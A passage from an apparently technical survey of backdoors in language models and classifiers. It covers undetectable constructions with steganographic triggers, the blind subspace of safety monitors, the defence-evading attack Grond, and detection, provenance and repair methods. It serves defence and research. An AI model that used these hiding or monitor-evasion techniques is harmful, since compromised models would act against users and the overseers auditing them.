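We can show that no efficient test detects the backdoor by replacing the stored value with a truly random string of $2\lambda$ bits. Because $G$ is secure, no efficient test can detect the replacement. $G$ has at most $2^\lambda$ outputs among the $2^{2\lambda}$ possible strings, so the random string is an output of $G$ with probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$. If it is not an output of $G$, no input can activate the backdoor, so the circuit behaves exactly like the clean one, and the obfuscation hides the remaining difference in the code. For classifiers, Kalavasis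 and colleagues add a digital signature so that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

Their backdoored language model contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a secret in the prompt determines which one answers. The secret is hidden inside ordinary text, a technique called steganography. They suggest, for example, a code in which a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. The theorem assumes that a suitable code exists, and the version for language models lacks non-replicability. They acknowledge that correcting typos in the prompt could stop this trigger, but expect that an attacker could find another.

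Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) still calls indistinguishability obfuscation impractical. The theorem is also limited because it compares a backdoored obfuscated model only with a clean obfuscated model. Neither looks like an ordinary checkpoint, so a user who cannot tell them apart can still refuse to run either.

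Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient adversary can trigger their backdoor, even with full access to the weights, but the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. An auditor might therefore notice an unusual circuit in the model without being able to find the input that triggers it.

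### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues already proposed averaging a model's outputs over random noise added to the input. For models whose output is a number between −1 and 1, they proved that the averaged model $\bar h$ satisfies

$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt 2}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|,$$

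where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. This holds for any model, however maliciously designed. But more noise makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plan for larger changes to the input.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, took a different approach, based on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo some $N$, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. The technique computes $x + y$ by drawing a random number $r$, using $P$ to compute $x + r$ and $y - r$, and using $P$ again to add the results. Each of the three calls is wrong with probability 15%, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and doesn't require knowing which inputs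 are faulty.

One defense applies to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of $n$ numbers. To label an input $x^*$, the defender draws two random points on a line with $x^*$, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. The defender queries the model at both points, extrapolates linearly to $x^*$, repeats this several times and takes the median. The attacker can corrupt the answers at $x^*$ and everywhere near it, but cannot corrupt many ordinary inputs without ruining the model's measured accuracy. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because it queries only points close to $x^*$, all of which the attacker may have corrupted.

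The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on $n$. Its weakness is that errors grow when the defender extends the line. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ at $x^*$, the basic version needs a model accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that is 0.000005. If the errors in the true labels are harmless random noise, an improved version needs accuracy only to within about $\delta/n^{9/10}$, or roughly 0.0002, ignoring constant factors. For polynomials of degree $k$, the error can grow by a factor of $n^{O(k)}$.

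For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, the defender can produce a whole clean model. This works if the correct answers are close to a sum of a few large terms, each depending on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". Shallow decision trees are an example. Any accurate model must contain the same large terms, so the defender can find them by querying the suspect model and then estimate their sizes from fresh labelled data. The clean model does not depend on which accurate model the attacker supplied.

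These proofs assume nothing about the suspect model except its accuracy, which the defender can measure. But they assume that the right answers have a simple mathematical form and that the inputs follow a known distribution, usually uniform. Neither assumption holds for answering questions in natural language, so the results do not provide a way to clean a language model.

### Why poisoned labels cannot carry a secret

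In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker who only poisons training data can get the protection of a secret key. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's setting, $V$ can influence the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

The argument is short. Suppose that training on a poisoned sample $S$ produces a model whose backdoor responds to the right inputs, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_1$ on triggers and $\varepsilon_0$ on other inputs. Let $h_S(x)$ be 1 if the backdoor activates on $x$. Then

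$$\Pr[h_S(x) \ne V(x)] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1),$$

so the training procedure has learned $V$ from labelled examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn $V$ too. And if $V$ is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, poisoning cannot install it in the first place.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made $V$ as hard to learn as a lattice problem.

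The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, which someone who has just downloaded a model does not, so it does not guarantee that a defender will find a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who control the random numbers used in training or write to the weights directly, and Kaneko names the constructions of Goldwasser and Draguns as examples. An attacker who edits a checkpoint can insert a key without training the model, so the theorem does not cover cryptographic weight-space backdoors.

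### How far the theory reaches real edits

| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier with long enough inputs | Efficient testers limited to queries | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient testers who read the weights | Hard lattice problems |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | Any tester, apart from a small advantage | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems to keep others from matching it |
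| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | Efficient testers who read the weights | Obfuscation, one-way functions and, for text, a steganographic code |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformers with built-in cryptographic functions | Not fully hidden, but no efficient search finds the trigger | Security of those functions |

No proof of white-box undetectability covers an ordinary trained transformer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* explains one reason. In the 2022 constructions, the honest weights come from a known random distribution, which defines what a backdoored model has to resemble. Nobody has such a description of a trained language model's weights, so an attacker cannot prove that an edit is hidden, and a defender has no exact standard for what counts as abnormal.

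The edits that researchers have made to real language models come with no proof of this kind, and they leave measurable traces. A defender who has a reference checkpoint, which the theory's testers lack, can compare it with the file and find every weight that ROME, Lazarus or GPT-6 Astra changed. Even without a reference checkpoint, the traces may be enough to reveal an edit, since Microsoft reported that AI agents can detect edits like those of Lazarus. The triggers are also mostly fixed words or symbols, so a defender who has seen one can recognise it again.

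The black-box results are more relevant in practice. The signature construction applies to any classifier, including one built on a language model, and work by Draguns and colleagues indicates that transformer weights can hold the necessary circuits. Passing any feasible number of test prompts therefore cannot rule out a backdoor, however the tester chooses them. Sutton and colleagues' bound on finding a randomly drawn trigger supports the same conclusion without using cryptography. It is still unknown whether an attacker could also hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights of an ordinary language model. Kalavasis and colleagues ask whether anything weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough.

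## Checking a checkpoint: provenance, comparison, scanning and repair

No test of behaviour can catch every backdoor, but someone who downloads a model still has to decide whether to run it. Input-space certificates assume clean agreement, and poisoning certificates assume a trustworthy starting checkpoint. Evidence for either assumption has to come from the file's history or from examining the file.

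### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing one bit of one weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. If a downloaded checkpoint has the same fingerprint as the developer's original, then $\theta' = \theta$, and the two models give the same output on every input, with or without a trigger, which no sample of prompts could establish.

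A matching fingerprint is only as trustworthy as its source. An attacker who can replace a checkpoint on a download page can often replace the fingerprint published beside it. A digital signature solves this problem, because only the holder of the secret key can sign the fingerprint.

Tanveer names two signing mechanisms that model publishers can use. Sigstore, an open service for signing software, ties a signature to an account the signer has logged in to and records it in a public log, so developers don't have to guard a long-lived key. Signed commits show whose key signed each change to a repository. Other tools record which model descends from which.

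All of these identify a signer or an origin. Huynh and Hardouin could have validly signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", because the misspelt name belonged to them. A user therefore has to know in advance which identity to expect. A signature also can't reveal an edit that an insider made before signing.

Many people run a converted checkpoint instead of the developer's own file. Quantizing or merging a checkpoint changes its fingerprint, so the original signature doesn't cover the new file, and the user has to trust whoever converted it. Users can avoid this by converting the signed original themselves. Training is much harder to repeat than conversion. Programmers can rebuild some software from its source code and compare the result with the distributed file, but few users can afford to retrain a language model, and small differences in hardware or software can change the resulting weights.

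### A proof about an adapter

A publisher can also prove a property of the weights without revealing all of them. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for LoRA adapters that change an attention layer's value projection, the matrix that determines what information the layer extracts from each token's vector.

A safety monitor can read a model's internal vectors through a fixed linear map $M$. If $Mx = 0$ for some vector $x$, then $x$ has no effect on the monitor's readings, so no later processing of them can detect it. These vectors form the monitor's blind subspace, which can be large. In GPT-2, a monitor that reads the queries and keys of one attention head has a blind subspace of 640 out of 768 dimensions. An adapter can respond to a signal in this subspace while the monitor's readings stay the same.

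Looking for suspicious activity in the blind subspace does not work, because harmless adapters use it as well. On every statistic that Dahlem and Vieira evaluated, the honest and backdoored adapters overlapped. They therefore have the publisher build the adapter so that it cannot read the blind subspace at all. In the adapter's product $BA$, $A$ reads the incoming vector and $B$ writes the result. The publisher constructs $A$ as $CM$ for some matrix $C$, which gives

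$$BAx = BCMx = 0 \quad \text{whenever } Mx = 0.$$

The publisher then proves in zero knowledge that $A - CM = 0$, that is, without revealing $A$ or $C$ to the verifier. The verifier computes $M$ from the public base model, so the publisher cannot choose a convenient monitor. Producing a proof took 6.4 to 48 seconds, and checking one took at most 0.35 seconds.

Suppose vectors have three entries and a monitor receives only the first two. An adapter whose reading row is $(2, 1, 5)$ also responds to the third entry, so no $C$ satisfies the equation. The row $(2, 1, 0)$ satisfies it with $C = (2, 1)$.

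The second adapter could still contain a backdoor. If the trigger appears in the first two entries, the monitor receives the signal but may not recognise it as a trigger. Dahlem and Vieira also explicitly assume, rather than prove, that the monitor measures something relevant to safety. An operator can shrink the blind subspace by adding directions to the monitor. In tests on two instruction-following tasks, adapters kept 98–99% of their usefulness under every monitor design.

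A larger gap, for weight-space backdoors, is that the method does not check the base model for tampering. ROME, BadEdit and Lazarus change the base model's matrices, and running an adapter with a valid proof on top of such an edit would not remove it. The guarantee also does not cover what a server loads, unless a separate check at loading time confirms that it is the certified adapter.

### Comparing a file with a reference checkpoint

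A reference checkpoint reveals every changed weight, but an auditor still has to decide whether the change is malicious. Tanveer's edit of Phi-2 barely moved the model's outputs on eight prompts, but it stood out in the weights. For each row $i$ of a matrix, Tanveer computed the size of the change and expressed it as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average row:

$$d_i = \|w'_i - w_i\|, \qquad z_i = \frac{d_i - \bar d}{\mathrm{sd}(d)}.$$

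The test flagged any row above 3, and the largest score in the edited Phi-2 was 226.

The reported z-score seems to measure how isolated the change was, not how strong it was. If exactly one of $n$ rows has changed, its z-score is $\sqrt{n-1}$, whatever the size of the change. Phi-2's embedding matrix has 51,200 rows, and $\sqrt{51{,}199}$ is 226.27, which matches the reported score to two decimal places. Tanveer's edits of Qwen2.5 3B and a small DeepSeek model scored 105 and 92, although neither edited model produced the attacker's text.

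A more telling comparison used three altered copies of Llama 3.2 3B. One had its feed-forward matrices edited directly, one had learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and one had undergone harmless fine-tuning. Tanveer also sampled 39 outputs from the first two and searched them for the text the backdoor was meant to produce.

| Copy of Llama 3.2 3B | Matrices changed | Largest z-score | Outputs containing the planted text |
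|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 | 0 of 39 |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | 31 of 39 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 196 | 14.1 | – |

The weight test flagged the poisoned fine-tune, the harmless fine-tune and the edited model, so an auditor who rejected every flagged file would also reject honest fine-tunes. The two fine-tunes look almost identical in the weights. Sampling exposed the poisoned one because it had memorised its training examples and repeated them. Sampling could not expose the edited model this way because it had no such examples to repeat.

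The comparison is more useful when the publisher has made a claim about the file. A single changed weight contradicts a claim that the file is an exact copy of a known model. If the publisher describes ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network, changes confined to three matrices need an explanation.

### Scanning without a reference

Tanveer also built a scanner for cases where no reference is available. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, looks for unusual internal activity, and inserts promising tokens into typical chat prompts. It then searches the answers for requests to run programs, download files or take similar actions. In an edited Llama 3.2 3B model, it found a reserved token that made the model output a request to open the calculator. A scan took between 7 seconds and two and a half minutes.

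| Actual state of the file | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

Every file in this collection was judged either "backdoored" or "suspicious", so a company that admitted only files judged "clean" would admit none. It would be more useful to reject the files judged "backdoored" and admit the rest, which are 17 clean files and one backdoored one. This lowers the share of backdoored files from 23% to 6%. The "suspicious" verdict adds nothing to this decision because all the admitted files received it.

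The collection presumably has a much higher proportion of backdoored models than a public hub. If one hub model in 1,000 were backdoored and the scanner caught 80% of such models, about one admitted model in 5,000 would be backdoored, a fivefold reduction in risk. But the scanner caught four of five backdoored models, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. It raised no false alarms on the 17 clean files, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 16%. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean that about 12 of every 13 alarms on the hub were false.

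These calculations are probably optimistic, because Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on some of the same files. The strongest verdict also depends on finding an action such as opening a program, which a backdoor that makes a news classifier answer "Sports" does not produce. The scanner cannot try every phrase, so it may miss a long or unusual trigger. Tanveer presents the tool as a way to decide which files need investigation, and the results support that use better than they support automatic admission.

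### Letting a model talk to itself

A user who can only send text to a model has fewer options. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, feed each answer back to the model as its next prompt. They expect the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually to include a trigger from it.

They fine-tuned six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters on eleven kinds of backdoor, then started conversations from 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe. Within ten steps, the method found a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, with two false positives. Repeating the same prompt found a backdoor in only one combination. The 23 successes covered five of the six models, so a user who tries several prompts has a much better chance of finding a backdoor than the 19%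 rate for a single prompt suggests. The method never found the backdoor in the sixth model. Stopping after four steps identified the same five models with no false positives and 60% fewer queries.

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the method relies on the model reproducing its fine-tuning data. A direct edit may leave no such data to reproduce. Tanveer's sampling test exposed the poisoned model but not the edited one, which suggests that self-feeding could miss many weight-space backdoors. The tester must also recognise a malicious answer, which is easier when the answer is an obvious attack string than when it is a wrong label.

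### Disturbing the weights to expose a backdoor

In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for backdoors by slightly changing the suspect model's weights. They reason that a backdoor's neurons stay inactive on ordinary text, but that a small, well-chosen change to the weights can activate them without the trigger. A clean model has no such shortcut to the attacker's answer.

The test takes a few texts from one class and searches for a limited change to one attention layer that makes the model assign them to another class, $t$. It then applies the same change to texts that played no part in the search and records how far the score for $t$ exceeds the best rival score:

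$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = \mathrm{score}_t(x) - \max_{y \ne t}\, \mathrm{score}_y(x).$$

If the change has activated a backdoor, the new texts should all move to class $t$ in much the same way, so the values of $\mathrm{LD}$ cluster tightly. If the change works only because of a quirk in the few texts used in the search, the values spread out. The method measures this spread as an entropy and reports a backdoor when the entropy for any pair of classes falls below a fixed threshold.

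The researchers proved a version of this difference for a simple two-layer text classifier. Under their assumptions, no weight change of relative size $\varepsilon$ moves most texts of one class to the other in the clean model, but some change of that size does in the backdoored model. In terms of parameter-space certificates, the backdoored model tolerates less change to its weights. The fragility that makes such certificates weak can therefore help a defender detect a backdoor.

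The average F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, was above 0.95 on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers built from BERT and RoBERTa. The triggers were styles, sentence structures and other features without a fixed wording. Methods that try out candidate words handle such triggers badly. Backdoors that worked less reliably were harder to find, and detection fell to 80% when the attack success rate (ASR) was about 82%.

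The attacks in these experiments inserted their backdoors through training. Lazarus also relies on neurons that are inactive on ordinary text, so the idea might apply to direct edits, but the published tests don't include one. Zeng and colleagues extended the method to generative models that produce toxic text after a trigger. They acknowledge the difficulty of extending it to backdoors that always produce one particular sequence, such as a forced command to an agent.

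### Repairing a suspect model

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still try to remove one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) first searches for a short string that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless. It then compares each neuron's average activity with and without that string, and shrinks the weights of the roughly 0.1% of neurons whose activity changes most.

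*Backdoor Collapse* describes Locphylax, a method for removing an unknown backdoor by first adding known ones. The defender trains the model to give the same response to two new triggers, using an extra penalty to make the model represent them alike. In the experiments, the attacker's unknown trigger then tended to produce the defender's response too. When the defender retrained the model to answer correctly when the known triggers were present, the unknown trigger also mostly stopped working.

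*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) trains the suspect model on additional harmless data instead of new backdoors, then makes it unlearn that data by pushing its internal representation of the data in the opposite direction. This also disrupts the existing backdoor while preserving any watermark the owner added to prove ownership.

| Method | Direct edits tested | Trained backdoors tested | Average ASR before → after |
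|---|---|---|---|
| Critical-neuron pruning | BadEdit, JailbreakEdit | Two kinds | 65.2% → 2.9% |
| Locphylax | BadEdit on news topics | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 96.6% → 4.4% (fine-tuning only) |
| BackFlush | None | Fine-tuning | 95.1% → 0.8% |

The abstract of *Backdoor Collapse* reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% for the whole method. This figure is the mean of the results for fine-tuned backdoors in three models (5.88%, 2.92% and 4.42%), so it doesn't cover direct edits. In separate tests on BadEdit and on backdoors from human feedback, the remaining success rates were between 0% and 8.25%. These results are encouraging, but BadEdit on a four-way news task is a much simpler target than an edit that removes refusals.

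Critical-neuron pruning has the best evidence on direct edits, because two of the four attacks it was tested on are direct edits, and one of those, JailbreakEdit, targets refusals. The published attack success rates are averages over all four attacks, so the rate for any one attack is at most four times the average. After repair, the average for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.26%, so no single attack succeeded more than 1.04% of the time. That limit is 1.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.04% for Qwen3 8B. For Llama 2 7B, the average was 9.39%, so one attack could have succeeded up to 38% of the time. The repaired models kept about 97% of their performance on general tests. In a trial on Llama 2 70B, pruning cut the average attack success rate from 56.5% to 7.3%.

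The search step accepted a string if its success rate reached 90% of the rate for the attacker's original trigger, a threshold that a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate. Most of the strings it found were gibberish that didn't resemble the planted trigger. Searches such as GCG find similar strings in models that nobody has tampered with, so finding one doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, although pruning the neurons that respond to it may remove a backdoor if there is one.

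BackFlush reports the lowest figures, but the evidence for them is the weakest. Rachapudi and colleagues reran Locphylax on their own backdoors and found that it left success rates of 13% to 27%, well above the 3% to 6% in its original paper. Different triggers and outputs could explain the gap. But in their table of results by trigger type, the undefended success rates and clean accuracies for typos, repeated words and phrases are identical, to two decimals, to those in *Backdoor Collapse* for Mistral, Llama and Qwen. Those numbers measure something else, so this is probably a copying error. The paper also describes experiments on 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Qwen, but its table lists versions with 8 and 7 billion. Its detector needs a clean baseline model for comparison, a requirement the paper criticises in other defences.

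Simpler repairs give inconsistent results. In the Locphylax experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left average attack success rates of 41% for Mistral and about 90% for Llama and Qwen. Rounding weights to 4 bits stopped Tanveer's edited models from producing the exact target text, but Li and colleagues found that it only reduced their average attack success rate from 65% to 52%. One of the edits to moderation models also survived rounding.

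The researchers in these studies all knew the trigger, so they could measure success rates by testing whether it still worked. Someone who repairs a downloaded model as a precaution has no known trigger to test, so they cannot tell whether the repair worked.

### Attackers who know the defences

Attackers can read published defences too, so testing a defence against older attacks can overstate its protection. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 existing attacks on image classifiers against 17 defences, nine of which prune or fine-tune the weights. On a standard set of small photographs, each attack failed against at least one of those nine.

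They traced the weakness to a few conspicuous neurons. For a neuron with output $f(x)$, they averaged the change that the trigger causes over a set of clean images:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\| f(x) - f(T(x)) \big\|.$$

Some neurons in backdoored networks had far higher values than any neuron in a clean network. A defender can't compute these values without the trigger, but many pruning and fine-tuning methods find the same neurons indirectly.

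The researchers then built an attack, Grond, that takes such defences into account during training and spreads the backdoor over many neurons. With 5% of the training images poisoned, its success rate averaged 92% across four pruning defences and 93% across five fine-tuning defences. It also evaded five methods for detecting backdoored models. Grond is a trained backdoor in an image network, and its results do not show that a direct edit to a language model could evade similar defences and detection methods.

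DFBA, one of the 12 older attacks, edits the weights directly to build a path through the network that uses one neuron in almost every layer. Pruning was effective against such a concentrated change, reducing the average ASR from 100% to 5%. Fine-tuning was unreliable, as two of the five methods left the ASR at 100% and a third left it at 58%. The same defence can evidently work well against one kind of backdoor and fail completely against another, so a user who knows neither the attack nor the trigger has no basis for choosing a defence.

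CLIBE tests its detector against three attacks designed to evade it, including one that keeps the backdoor out of the layer the detector perturbs, and reports that the detector still worked. This is better evidence than tests against attackers who ignore the defence. However, it covers only the attacks tested, and the cryptographic constructions rule out a guarantee against all backdoors.

### What repair costs a clean model

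Not knowing which defence will work is a reason to apply several, but each can reduce a model's accuracy. Papers usually measure this loss by comparing a backdoored model before and after repair. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that this comparison mixes the effect of removing the backdoor with the effect the method has on any model.

They separate the two by training a twin with the same recipe and random seed but with almost no poisoned data, at most ten images, and then applying the same defence $\mathcal{D}$ to it. If $Q$ is accuracy on clean inputs, the twin's loss is

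$$Q(\theta_{\text{twin}}) - Q(\mathcal{D}\theta_{\text{twin}}).$$

They call this the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. In a standard test with image classifiers, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth destroyed the model. One pruning method lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, but by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

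A defence can also appear to improve a model. For three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, a widely used test suite, the training settings never lower the learning rate, so the models are less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning them as a defence then completes their training and raises their accuracy. When Xu and colleagues corrected the settings for one of these attacks, the average effect of three defences on the twin's accuracy changed from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78.

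The experiments behind these figures used image classifiers, but the same question arises for language models. Locphylax raised Mistral's average clean accuracy from 93.45% to 94.59%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 93.77% but left much of the backdoor in place. Some or all of Locphylax's gain may therefore come from additional training on the task. Running Locphylax on a matching model without a backdoor would show how much. It would also show how Locphylax affects the accuracy of clean models, which matters most to users if, as seems likely, most of the models they download are clean.
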